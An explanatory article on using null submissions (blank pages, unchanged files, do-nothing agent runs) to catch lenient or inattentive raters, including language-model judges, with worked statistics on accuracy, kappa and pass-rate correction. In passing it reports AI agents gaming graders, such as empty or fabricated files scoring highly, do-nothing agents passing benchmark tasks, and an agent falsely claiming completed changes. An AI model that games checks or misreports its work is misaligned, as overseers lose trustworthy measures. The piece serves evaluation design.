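# Null submissions: using empty or non-working responses to detect raters who pass everything

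## What a null submission is and what it checks

A null submission is a response that the people running a study know in advance to contain no successful work, such as a blank page, an unchanged file, or a run in which a software agent took no action. They place it among real responses to check whether the rater gives it a failing grade. The method can be used wherever a person or a program grades work, including in school examinations, paid annotation, software testing, and the scoring of AI systems.

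Two markers each grade the same ten essays and one blank page, shuffled together. Both pass all ten essays, but only one fails the blank page. Nobody could tell the markers apart from the essays alone. The blank page also casts doubt on the essay verdicts of the marker who passed it, because those passes may have had little to do with what the essays contained.

A *rater* is the person, language model or test program that assigns the verdict. The trial with the blank page is a *floor check*, which tests whether a rater gives null submissions the lowest score, or another score the designers fixed beforehand. An *always-pass rater* accepts every response. The second marker may be one, but we can't tell from eleven verdicts. A study's *primary endpoint* is the one outcome its researchers name in advance as their main result, such as the pass rate or the agreement between two raters. An always-pass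 rater can make this result look excellent. Designers also use two other control items alongside null submissions. A *reference solution* is a response they know to be correct, so a working rater must pass it. A *near-miss* is wrong in one small respect, so a working rater must fail it.

In a floor check on real data, some responses usually score above the floor. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of how AI systems adapt to individual users, includes an audit of 192 responses in which a model had declined to answer. The expected score for these refusals was between 1.0 and 1.5, and 82.8% fell in that range. But 9.4% scored 2.0 or more, and 3.1%, or six refusals, scored 3.0 or more. The average was 1.27, so looking only at the average would miss these high scores.

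### Verdict against truth

Every pass-or-fail verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on what the rater decided and what the response really was.

| | Response is valid | Response is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater passes it** | correct pass (hit) | false pass (false alarm) |
| **Rater fails it** | wrongful fail (miss) | correct fail (correct rejection) |

The words in brackets come from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions about whether something is present. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces them with a radiologist searching a scan for a tumour. The tumour is present or absent and the doctor answers yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes.

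Each rate used to describe a rater is calculated from a single column. The *true positive rate* is the share of valid responses that the rater passes. The *true negative rate* is the share of invalid responses that the rater fails. The *false-pass rate* is the share of invalid responses that the rater passes, or one minus the true negative rate. If a batch has 40 valid responses and 10 invalid ones, and a rater passes 36 of the valid and 3 of the invalid, the true positive rate is 36/40, or 90%, the true negative rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the false-pass rate is 3/10, or 30%. For an always-pass rater, these rates are 100%, 0% and 100% on any batch.

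Because all ten essays are good, the right-hand column is empty. The true negative rate is therefore zero divided by zero, and marking more good essays won't change that. Null submissions add entries to that column, and they take little effort to label because recognizing a blank page doesn't require an expert.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that had this problem in its own coding. Five raters, two people and three language-model passes, applied the same rules to the same 28 cases, all of which the researchers expected to be positive. One human coder said yes to so many that kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, collapsed for that coder, though it held up for a more conservative model. For a later series, the researchers added known negatives as decoys so that kappa would still be usable if a rater said yes to nearly everything.

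### Blanks, catch trials and negative controls

The idea is much older than language models. Analytical chemists run a blank, a sample with little or none of the substance they want to measure. Any reading it gives must come from the reagents, residues or surroundings, and they subtract it from the readings of real samples. Biologists use a negative control, a part of the experiment that should show no effect. Experimental psychologists were running similar checks on people by the 1890s. Henri and Tawney, in *Ueber die Trugwahrnehmung zweier Punkte bei der Berührung eines Punktes der Haut*, touched subjects' forearms with a single point after telling them only that one point or two would come. Two subjects, given 78 such trials each, reported feeling two points 66 and 64 times. Psychologists now call a trial with the stimulus missing a catch trial. In *Concurrent perception of competing predictions*,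 a vision experiment, a fifth of all trials showed no target dot, which let the researchers estimate how often each participant reported a dot that was not there. In one hearing-test procedure that *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures* tested on smartphones, a false alarm on a catch trial restarts the measurement.

Henri and Tawney's subjects had to describe each sensation in detail, with at least two minutes between trials, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their errors. The experimenters attributed the errors mainly to the physiology of the skin and partly to expectation. When they showed a subject two points but touched the skin with one, one subject felt two points in 39 of 49 trials and the other in 40 of 51. When they showed one point and touched with one, the figures fell to 4 of 28 and 9 of 23. A rater who has only ever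 received real work is somewhat like a subject who has been shown two points, because the rater expects to find an answer on the page.

### What a pass proves and what a fail proves

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines a negative control, which it calls a null control, as a treatment whose outcome the experimenter assumes in advance to be zero. Zero is a convention. The null value would be one if the outcome were a ratio of two measurements, just as the lowest score on an essay scale may be 1 instead of 0.

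One example is a search for compounds that stop bacteria forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells on the plate receive a candidate compound. Others receive no compound, which should inhibit 0% of the growth, or an antibiotic that should inhibit 100%. The untreated wells show whether biofilm grows at all, and the antibiotic wells show whether it can be stopped. If either control gives an unexpected result, the results for the candidate compounds may not be reliable. In marking, the null submission corresponds to the untreated well and the reference solution to the antibiotic well. Both are needed because a rater who fails everything would correctly fail the null submission.

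A researcher learns much more from a floor check when a rater passes the null submission than when the rater rejects it. If a rater passes a true null, either the rater or the rule the rater applied is wrong. A single case is enough to show this, without estimating anyone's accuracy or getting a second opinion. However, a single case does not show how common such errors are, and the conclusion holds only if the submission really is null, which takes some care to ensure.

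When a rater fails the null, that proves much less, only that the rater can fail at least one kind of response. *AfterVibe* (2026) tested whether its automatic checks on computer code could tell right from wrong by holding the checks fixed and varying the code. It took 72 tasks on which the correct code passed, making that pass rate 100% by construction, and substituted other code. One of the two graders passed code from before the requested change, and code from some other task, 0–1% of the time, which is nearly flawless on a floor check. But the same grader passed partial code, which lacked some of the required functionality, 47% of the time.

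A blank may also fail without the rater seeing it. *ITAS* (2026) describes a tutoring system in which a language model decides whether a student's code passes. Students often press the button before they have written anything, so a small routine intercepts empty submissions to avoid unnecessary model calls. A researcher who submitted blanks to this system would see them all fail but would have tested only the routine, because a null submission must contain something to reach the model.

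Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for hidden bias in observational data. According to *Negative controls*, a review of the method, a clean result can come from two biases that cancel each other out. Similarly, a rater could give undeserved credit for an empty answer but mark everything down by about the same amount. The empty answer would then get the lowest score, and the check would miss both faults.

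### Three causes of a passed null

A null submission can pass because the rater did not look at it, because the rater looked but was lenient, or because the scoring rule awards credit for an empty or non-working response. These causes need largely different remedies, but the verdict is the same for all three.

A rater who doesn't look at a response gives verdicts unrelated to it. *One Tool, Many Languages* (2017), a paper on software that rewrites programs, describes using "canary" questions to catch such raters among the workers who rated the rewritten code. The canaries looked like the other questions. In two of them, one of the programs was plainly not a version of the original. In another, the two programs were identical, so the only acceptable answer was to rate them the same. The researchers rejected any submission that got a canary wrong, and they rejected all the work of anyone who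 sent two answers within 11 seconds of each other. Workers typically had either everything accepted or everything rejected. The researchers attributed this to a difference in skill, but one would also expect it if some workers were clicking through without looking.

Raters may mark an answer without reading it for reasons other than laziness. In The Telegraph India's *'Guesswork' blamed for low CBSE Class 12 marks*, two school principals allege that examiners in a national examination, which had moved to marking scanned scripts on screen, gave average marks to pages too blurred to read. One principal suggested that examiners might fear losing their ₹45 fee for a script if they rejected it after marking three-quarters of it. A blurred page is not a null submission, because the student did write something, and some examiners reportedly gave such pages no marks. But a mark for an unreadable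 page cannot depend on the answer, so giving average marks hurts high-achieving students and helps weak ones.

**A lenient rater** reads the blank and may well rank it last, but still passes it because the rater's standard is so low. With a pass mark of 40, for example, such a rater might give strong essays 90, weak ones 60 and the blank 45, which puts them in the right order but wrongly passes the blank. Research on human examiners has long treated severity as a separate trait from accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, starts from the finding that raters who track quality equally well can differ systematically in how harshly they mark. Severity shifted in all five of its comparisons between versions of a model, so a floor check on last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*,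 coders applying the same rules also varied, accepting from 15 to 26 of 28 cases. The paper attributes this to each rater's disposition rather than to whether the rater was a person or a model.

Leniency can also depend on who wrote the work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write projects and grade them. A model gave its own final submission about 9 percentage points more than the other models gave the same submission. A blank submission would not reveal this difference because it has no author.

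Money is another possible reason for passing a null submission. *'UP not for beginners'* (Parthiban, 2024) reports that at least four pharmacy students at a university in Uttar Pradesh passed an examination with 56% after writing a religious slogan and the names of cricketers in their scripts. External examiners re-marked the scripts at zero. According to NDTV, the university suspended two professors over allegations that they had extorted money from students in exchange for marks. If the allegations are true, the original examiners may have known what they were passing, rather than marked the scripts without reading them.

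If a study has kept the raw scores, they help distinguish leniency from inattention. A lenient rater still gives better responses higher scores and ranks the null submission last, whereas an inattentive rater's scores are unrelated to quality, so the null can rank anywhere.

**A scoring rule that awards credit for nothing** will pass a null submission however carefully the rater applies it, so replacing the rater doesn't help. If the rater is a program, it may not use any judgement that could be improved. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from ComtradeBench, a test in which an AI agent must download trade records page by page, remove the duplicates and submit a clean set. An empty data file, submitted with tidy metadata and an orderly log, received 0.648 out of 1 from the official scorer. The scorer never compared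 the submitted records with the true ones. It scored correctness by comparing the number of lines with the number the agent had declared, and it gave credit for robustness if the log showed a retry, whether or not the retry had fetched anything.

Zhang and colleagues also submitted a file of invented records, which scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The floor check reveals the fault, but a developer who responded by rejecting empty files would have fixed very little, because the scorer would still give near-perfect marks to fabricated data. They fixed the scorer by scoring the records against the truth.

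Averaging scores produces the same effect, even when no one intends it. *CogEvol* (2026) concerns interactive web pages for teaching, which a model generates and an automatic system scores on several dimensions. Interactivity has a weight of 0.3 out of 1.2, so a page on which no button works loses at most a quarter of the total score. If it scores 0.7 on everything else and zero on interactivity, it still gets about 0.53. Because the score is also used to train the model, a middling score for a non-working page gives the model an incentive to produce such pages. *CogEvol* therefore bypasses the average and assigns zero in four situations, including when none of a page's working controls produces a visible change and when a game's only button does nothing. The designers accept that some pages will score far lower than a human grader would rate them.

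In other cases, a null submission gets credit because of how the parts of a scoring system connect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a chapter but opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The system's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some tasks count as solved if the database ends up unchanged, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

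## How a good headline score hides a rater who passes everything

When most of the work in a batch is good, a rater who passes everything makes few mistakes. The rater has high accuracy, agrees with most other raters, and produces a pass rate close to the true one. A study might use any of these figures as its primary endpoint, but none would show that the rater cannot recognise failure.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness in model judges (language models used as raters). Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found 453 of the 5,973 pieces invalid,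 or about 7.5%.

Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The 14 judges unanimously passed 58% of the valid pieces and unanimously failed only 2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past every judge.

### Accuracy when failures are rare

Suppose a batch has 4,000 pieces of feedback, of which 300 (7.5%) are invalid. A rater who passes everything without reading it is right about the 3,700 valid pieces and wrong about the other 300, for an accuracy of 92.5%. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% passes 3,552 of the valid pieces and fails 75 of the invalid ones, so it is right about 3,627 pieces, or 90.7%. The judge has lower accuracy than the always-pass rater because it wrongly fails 148 valid pieces and catches only 75 invalid ones.

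The table adds a third rater, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest true negative rate and the lowest true positive rate of the 14 judges. All the scores assume that 7.5% of the feedback is invalid.

| Rater | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-pass rater | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 96.1% | 0 | 50% |
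| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 95.0% | 0.24 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 0.22 | 68.7% |

The always-pass rater ranks first on accuracy, and the judge that catches the most errors ranks last. The order is the same on F1, a common score that combines the share of valid work a rater passes with the share of the rater's passes that are valid. F1 gives no credit for correctly failing invalid work. It penalizes false passes, but when invalid work is rare, there are too few of them to lower the score much.

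Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. It reverses the order, and it does not change with the mix of good and bad work. A rater who passes everything scores 50% on any batch that contains both, the same as a coin toss would on average.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by their balanced accuracy. In one of its cases, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 clean responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. If every wrongly flagged response cost a lot of money, a company might still reasonably prefer Judge B, but the paper's argument is only about comparing AI systems by how often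 they do something. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked systems best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range, so many of the judges were worse than chance, and the gaps may be different among judges people would actually use.

### Agreement between raters

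Many studies have no record of which responses are truly valid, so they report how often two raters agree. Two raters who pass everything agree on every item and so get a perfect score.

Cohen's kappa is meant to guard against this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but gave out passes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

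The same formula can compare a rater with the truth. The typical judge in the table passes 94.4% of the feedback, and 92.5% of all the feedback is valid. By chance, the verdict and the truth would both be "valid" 87.3% of the time (0.944 × 0.925) and both be "invalid" 0.4% of the time, for a total of 87.8% after rounding. Observed agreement is 90.7%, so kappa is 0.029 / 0.122, or about 0.24. For the always-pass rater, observed and chance agreement are both 92.5%, so kappa is 0.

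If two raters pass everything, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If each rater instead fails one item in 100, and they fail different items, they agree 98% of the time but kappa is −0.01. A researcher who reported only the 98% would seem to have very reliable raters.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. A rater who correctly judges 90% of valid work and 90% of invalid work has a kappa against the truth of 0.80 when half the batch is invalid, 0.53 when 7.5% is invalid, and 0.14 when 1% is invalid. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are poor or only that failures are rare, and telling which requires separate accuracy rates for valid and invalid work. Collot and colleagues also object that when the truth is available, the goal should be for a judge to match it rather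 than to agree with another rater.

Adding null submissions to the batch also changes kappa, and can make the rater look better than it is. Suppose the typical judge also receives 300 blank responses and fails every one. Its kappa against the truth rises from 0.24 to 0.62, although it is no better at spotting bad feedback. Researchers who use null submissions should therefore calculate agreement on the real work separately.

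The gap between raw and corrected agreement also appears in real data. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and model judges mark nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One small judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa.

### How the pass rate depends on the rater

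The headline score is often just the share of responses that passed. That share depends on both the quality of the work and how readily the rater passes it.

Let *g* be the true share of valid work, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. Passes come from two places. Valid work makes up a share *g* of the batch, and the rater passes a fraction TPR of it. Invalid work makes up the remaining 1 − *g*, and the rater passes a fraction 1 − TNR of that. Adding the two gives:

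observed pass rate = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR)

For an always-pass rater, TPR is 1 and TNR is 0, so the pass rate is 100% whatever *g* is. For the typical judge, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the pass rate is 94.4% when 92.5% of the work is valid, which looks like a good estimate. But the same judge passes 85.5% of the work when half of it is valid, and 75% when none of it is.

The estimate looks good at 92.5% because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the point where they cancel exactly as (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is 94.9% for this judge. The judge's pass rate is too high when the true pass rate is below that point and too low when it is above. A team that validated this judge on a strong model would find almost no bias, and could then badly overrate a weak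 one.

The measured difference between two systems shrinks as well. If one system's true share of valid work is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the observed gap is 10 × (TPR + TNR − 1). The typical judge has TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.21, so it would show a gap of 2.1 points. An always-pass rater would show no gap, so a study testing whether a cheap system matches an expensive one would find that it does, even if the expensive one were much better.

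A lenient judge can still rank systems correctly even if its scores are wrong and it understates the gap between systems. In the trivia study, a simple program that passed any answer containing the reference text had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. However, such rankings are only reliable if the judge has the same error rates for every system, which is not always so.

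### Correcting the pass rate

If TPR and TNR are available, the equation can be solved for *g*:

*g* = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation for model judges. Rogan and Gladen first published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the typical judge's figures, it gives (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or about 92.4%. Taking the pass rate to a fourth decimal place gives the true 92.5%.

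The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so when that number is small, it magnifies every error in the inputs. For the typical judge, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in *g*. Errors in the judge's measured rates can distort the result even more. If researchers estimated its true positive rate as 94% instead of 96%, the formula would give 102% as the share of work that was valid. As TPR + TNR approaches 1, the error grows without limit. For a rater who passes everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the verdicts never vary and so contain no information about how much of the work is valid.

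Lee and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected estimate is divided by the square of TPR + TNR − 1. Even for a much better judge, with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, they calculate that a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labelled examples when the judge passes 30% of the work. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples for each of its two conditions, and concluded that this was too few for a precise corrected headline score.

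The correction works better when the rater is good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On labelled pairs, it was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the divisor was 0.84 and the correction magnified errors only slightly. But the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, some of which came from two human reviewers, and the labelled set had no such pairs. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

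### Voting and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several ways to get a reliable estimate from their 14 judges. They used each method to estimate the share of valid feedback from each of six models whose feedback people had labelled, and scored the method by its largest error. The worst single judge was too strict. It passed 75.2% of one model's feedback when 92.8% was valid, an error of 17.6 percentage points.

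A majority vote of the 14 judges had a largest error of 14.8 points. A rater who passes everything would have done better, with a largest error of 13.5 points, because it would report 100% for every model and the weakest model's feedback was 86.5% valid. The vote did badly partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote to fail. After the researchers repaired most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the vote's true negative rate was still only 19.2%.

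The next method, the minority veto, marks feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges do. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9%, kept the true positive rate at 95.5%, and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. It catches only modestly more errors because no voting rule can catch an error that every judge has passed. Finding that four votes worked best also required human labels.

The most accurate method used the pass-rate equation. Fourteen judges rating 14 models produce 196 pass rates, and the equation predicts each one from the model's share of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates. The 14 shares and 28 error rates make 42 unknowns. The researchers searched for the values that best reproduced the 196 pass rates while staying close to the human labels for some of the models. They gave errors in the true negative rate ten times the weight of errors in the true positive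 rate.

With no human labels, this regression had a largest error of 15.8 points. The researchers explain that a fit to the verdicts alone often reproduces the judges' own biases, and so overestimates the share of valid feedback. With one labelled set of feedback, the regression matched the best vote, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. The 1.2 comes from a slightly easier test, because using five labelled sets left only one model to predict each time. It is therefore an average over six single predictions, whereas the 2.8 for the minority veto is the worst of six. Still, the drop from 15.8 points shows how much the method depends on having some human-labelled work.

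### When error rates do not carry over

The regression assumes that each judge has the same two error rates for every model it rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this is false. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, was far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers, with a TPR + TNR − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's.

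The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put it behind by 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. This correction made a wrong result worse, and the result still looked certain. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to show which model was better. A different method, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers and adjusts them using the judge, did put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points.

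*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in general terms for judges of AI agents. A judge's accuracy varies with the kind of run, so its average rates on one agent's runs will mislead about another agent if the second produces more of the runs that are especially easy or hard for that judge.

The false-pass rate on blanks is unsuitable for the correction formula because raters can usually reject a blank much more easily than an ordinary mistake. The code-checking study described earlier found this when it tested partly complete code.

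Suppose the typical judge fails every blank, and a researcher takes this to mean that its true negative rate is 100%. The formula then changes the observed pass rate of 94.4% to 98.4%. The true share of valid work is 92.5%, so the uncorrected figure was closer. If only half the work were valid, the formula would give 89%. To estimate the true negative rate, researchers need a sample of the invalid work that the rater will actually judge, labelled by someone who can recognise it. It is best to treat the rate on blanks as a separate result.

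### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

A rater that fails most of the work can be as uninformative as one that passes everything. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied AI customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the test in which do-nothing agents scored well. A simulated customer talks to the agent about a retail order or a flight, and a mostly automatic check of the resulting records shows whether the agent completed the task. Three people read 150 of these conversations without knowing the outcome and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rated conversations both as a customer who saw only the conversation and as a supervisor who also saw the task and the agent's actions.

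| Rater | What the rater saw | Conversations rated satisfactory | Of these, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | conversation only | 40 | 23 (57.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as customer | conversation only | 84 | 50 (59.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 as customer | conversation only | 126 | 75 (59.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as supervisor | task and actions too | 63 | 30 (47.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 as supervisor | task and actions too | 57 | 29 (50.9%) |

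Ratings of 5 or more counted as satisfactory, or 4 or more for GPT-5.5, which graded about a point lower. In one conversation, a customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular style. The agent missed one order but reported that it had made the changes, and the human panel gave it 5.5 out of 7.

The 57.5% is the share of the panel's passes that were really failures, not the false-pass rate, which is the share of failures that the panel passed. The 150 conversations included 86 failures, and the panel passed 23 of them, or 27%. That rate alone makes the panel look fairly strict, but the panel also passed only 17 of the 64 conversations in which the agent succeeded, which is also 27%. Its TPR + TNR − 1 was therefore almost exactly zero, the same as for an always-pass rater. A floor check run without a reference solution could easily miss a problem like this.

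The panel was not careless. It was told to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, and its three members agreed well with one another. But it would be a mistake to use their ratings to measure whether agents complete tasks. Model raters did better when they could see what the agent had done. Across about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% of tasks failed. The task had failed in 20% of the conversations that the Claude supervisor rated satisfactory, compared with 32.7% of those rated satisfactory by a model that saw only the conversation.

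These results also show that lenient judges can rank systems, but less reliably when the systems are close. The supervisor ratings put 25 agents in nearly the same order as the automatic check. But when two agents' true success rates were within 10 points of each other, the Claude supervisor ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. Teams choosing between two versions of a product often compare agents this close.

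### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test a new drug against an existing one. If patients do equally well on both, the new drug may be as good as the old one, or neither drug may have worked in that trial. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance adopted by the US Food and Drug Administration, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial with equal results has not shown that it has this ability, because it found no difference between the treatments.

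*A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from migraine prevention. Patients' symptoms vary a lot, and roughly 21% of patients on placebo improve by half or more. An established drug may therefore fail to show its usual benefit in a particular trial. In such a trial, even an inert pill could appear no worse than the drug. An always-pass rater creates the same problem in a comparison of two AI systems, because both get the same score whether both work or neither does.

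The FDA guidance addresses this with a three-arm trial that compares the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect a drug that works, so comparing the new drug with the established one is informative. In a grading study, null submissions serve as the placebo and reference solutions as the established drug. A trial that can tell a working drug from a placebo may still be unable to tell a good drug from a slightly weaker one, and a floor check has the same limit.

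The guidance also describes how expectations can weaken a trial. Staff who know that every patient is receiving a potentially active drug may tend to read blood pressure as having returned to normal. A rater who knows that every response is a serious attempt could make a similar error. Careless work also tends to hide differences, so researchers who want to show that one drug is better have a strong reason to be careful. Those who want to show that two drugs are equivalent have less reason, because some kinds of carelessness help them. The same is true of researchers who hope to find that two AI systems score alike.

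Even so, trials that compare a new drug with an existing one often lack a placebo group. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a systematic review, found that only a small number had one and concluded that a placebo would probably have been unethical in most of the others. Lev and colleagues raise this objection for migraine trials, where patients in a placebo group can go 12 to 24 weeks without effective treatment. Without a placebo, researchers must argue from earlier trials that the existing drug reliably works under the same conditions. Researchers who grade essays or software seldom need such an argument, because they can give a rater a blank page without withholding treatment from anyone.

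## Choosing the null items and fixing their correct score

A blank page is the easiest null submission to make and to reject. Nulls that look more like real work can catch raters who would never pass a blank. Researchers need to decide each null's correct score before anyone starts marking.

### Kinds of null

A blank is a submission with no content, such as an empty file or a silent recording. Raters are likely to pass it only if they don't look at it or if they pass everyone for taking part.

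A null submission can be the starting material returned unchanged, such as an exam question copied onto the answer page or the code from before a requested change. It catches raters who check only that something of the right kind is there. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) used this kind of null on 105 long computer tasks, each divided into segments with their own automatic checks. The researchers ran each segment's checks just before work on that segment began, and the checks correctly reported a failure in 601 of 602 cases. A check that crashed did not count, because a crash does not show that the check detected missing work.

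Boilerplate is text that would suit almost any question, such as "The best course will depend on the circumstances, and it is wise to seek expert advice." It catches raters who reward a professional tone. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived, but a model judge gave the credit to a response that noted only that guidelines differ between regions.

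To see how common this was, they took 1,000 responses and had a language model delete whatever met a particular criterion, leaving the generic statements. Of the cases where the judges had given credit before, GPT-4o-mini still gave it in 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the language model deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore made the judges withhold credit more often, but far less often than they should have.

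Fluent off-topic text is a good answer to a different question. It catches a rater who marks the quality of the writing without checking whether it answers the question. Researchers can produce it easily by shuffling good answers among questions. *AfterVibe* did this with code, making sure that no task kept its own code. Researchers should check that the two questions don't overlap, because an essay on the causes of the First World War might earn some marks on a question about alliances.

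The subtlest null is a claim of completion when no work was done, such as a message that a bug is fixed, attached to an unchanged file. It catches raters who trust the claim. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, requires a grader of AI agents to fail a run in which the agent accomplishes nothing, and also one in which it states the required answers but never makes the required changes to a database. *Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 tasks in business software, guards against a related trick, in which an agent types a low price into an order to make the purchase look cheap. Its grader calculates the spending from the suppliers' actual offers.

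A false claim is a fair test of a rater's care only if the rater can see the work. The human panel described earlier, which rated customer-service conversations, could not see the agents' actions. If a panel like that believes a false claim, the researchers should attribute the error to the missing information rather than to carelessness.

### Working out the correct score

The correct score for a null is not always zero. Suppose a medical question has this rubric:

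| Criterion | Points available | Points for a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | 5 | 0 |
| Gives the correct dose | 3 | 0 |
| Does not recommend antibiotics | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 2 |

If a blank earns 20% under the rubric, a rater who gives it 20% has scored it correctly, and researchers who expected zero would wrongly blame the rater. They can avoid this by applying the rubric to each null themselves, one criterion at a time, and recording the total before they see the raters' scores, since afterward they could explain away almost any result.

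Some model judges have explicit instructions to give credit for leaving something out. The judge prompt in *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the whole response is "Apples are red" and the judge should mark the criterion "Does not mention strawberries" as satisfied. *RuACT* (2026) uses the same example. This is a sensible way to read a single criterion, but it means that a blank response gets every point a rubric offers for omissions.

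One remedy is to rescale the scores so that a blank gets zero:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the correct score for a blank, written as a fraction, so here it is 0.2.

| Response | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 100% |
| Correct diagnosis and dose, but recommends antibiotics | 80% | 75% |
| Correct diagnosis only, no antibiotics | 70% | 62.5% |
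| Blank | 20% | 0% |
| Recommends antibiotics and nothing else | 0% | −25% |

The negative score is reasonable, because harmful advice is worse than none. Rescaling never changes the order of the responses to a single question, but it can change which of two systems scores higher over many questions, because the floor differs between questions. A score of 60% becomes 50% if the floor is 20%, and zero if the floor is 60%. The pass mark needs rescaling too.

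Fan and Yoon use the same formula, in points, to train language models. They subtract the points that the rubric gives by default and divide by the points that remain. They work out the default from the meaning of the criteria and never from actual responses, which is also the right approach for a floor check. If researchers used each rater's own average score for blanks as the floor, the average blank would score zero even for very lenient raters, so the check would not detect them.

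Another remedy is to turn the criterion into a penalty. "Recommends antibiotics" is then worth −2, and the score is the total divided by the 8 positive points, so a blank gets 0/8. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) scores legal and financial advice this way, and words each criterion to check whether something good or bad is present. *LexRubric* (2026), another legal test, instructs the judge to deduct points only if the fault appears in the response.

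*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores omissions and errors differently. On three of its scales, a criterion scores 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. A blank response therefore scores 0, the same as a response that meets one criterion and makes errors on two.

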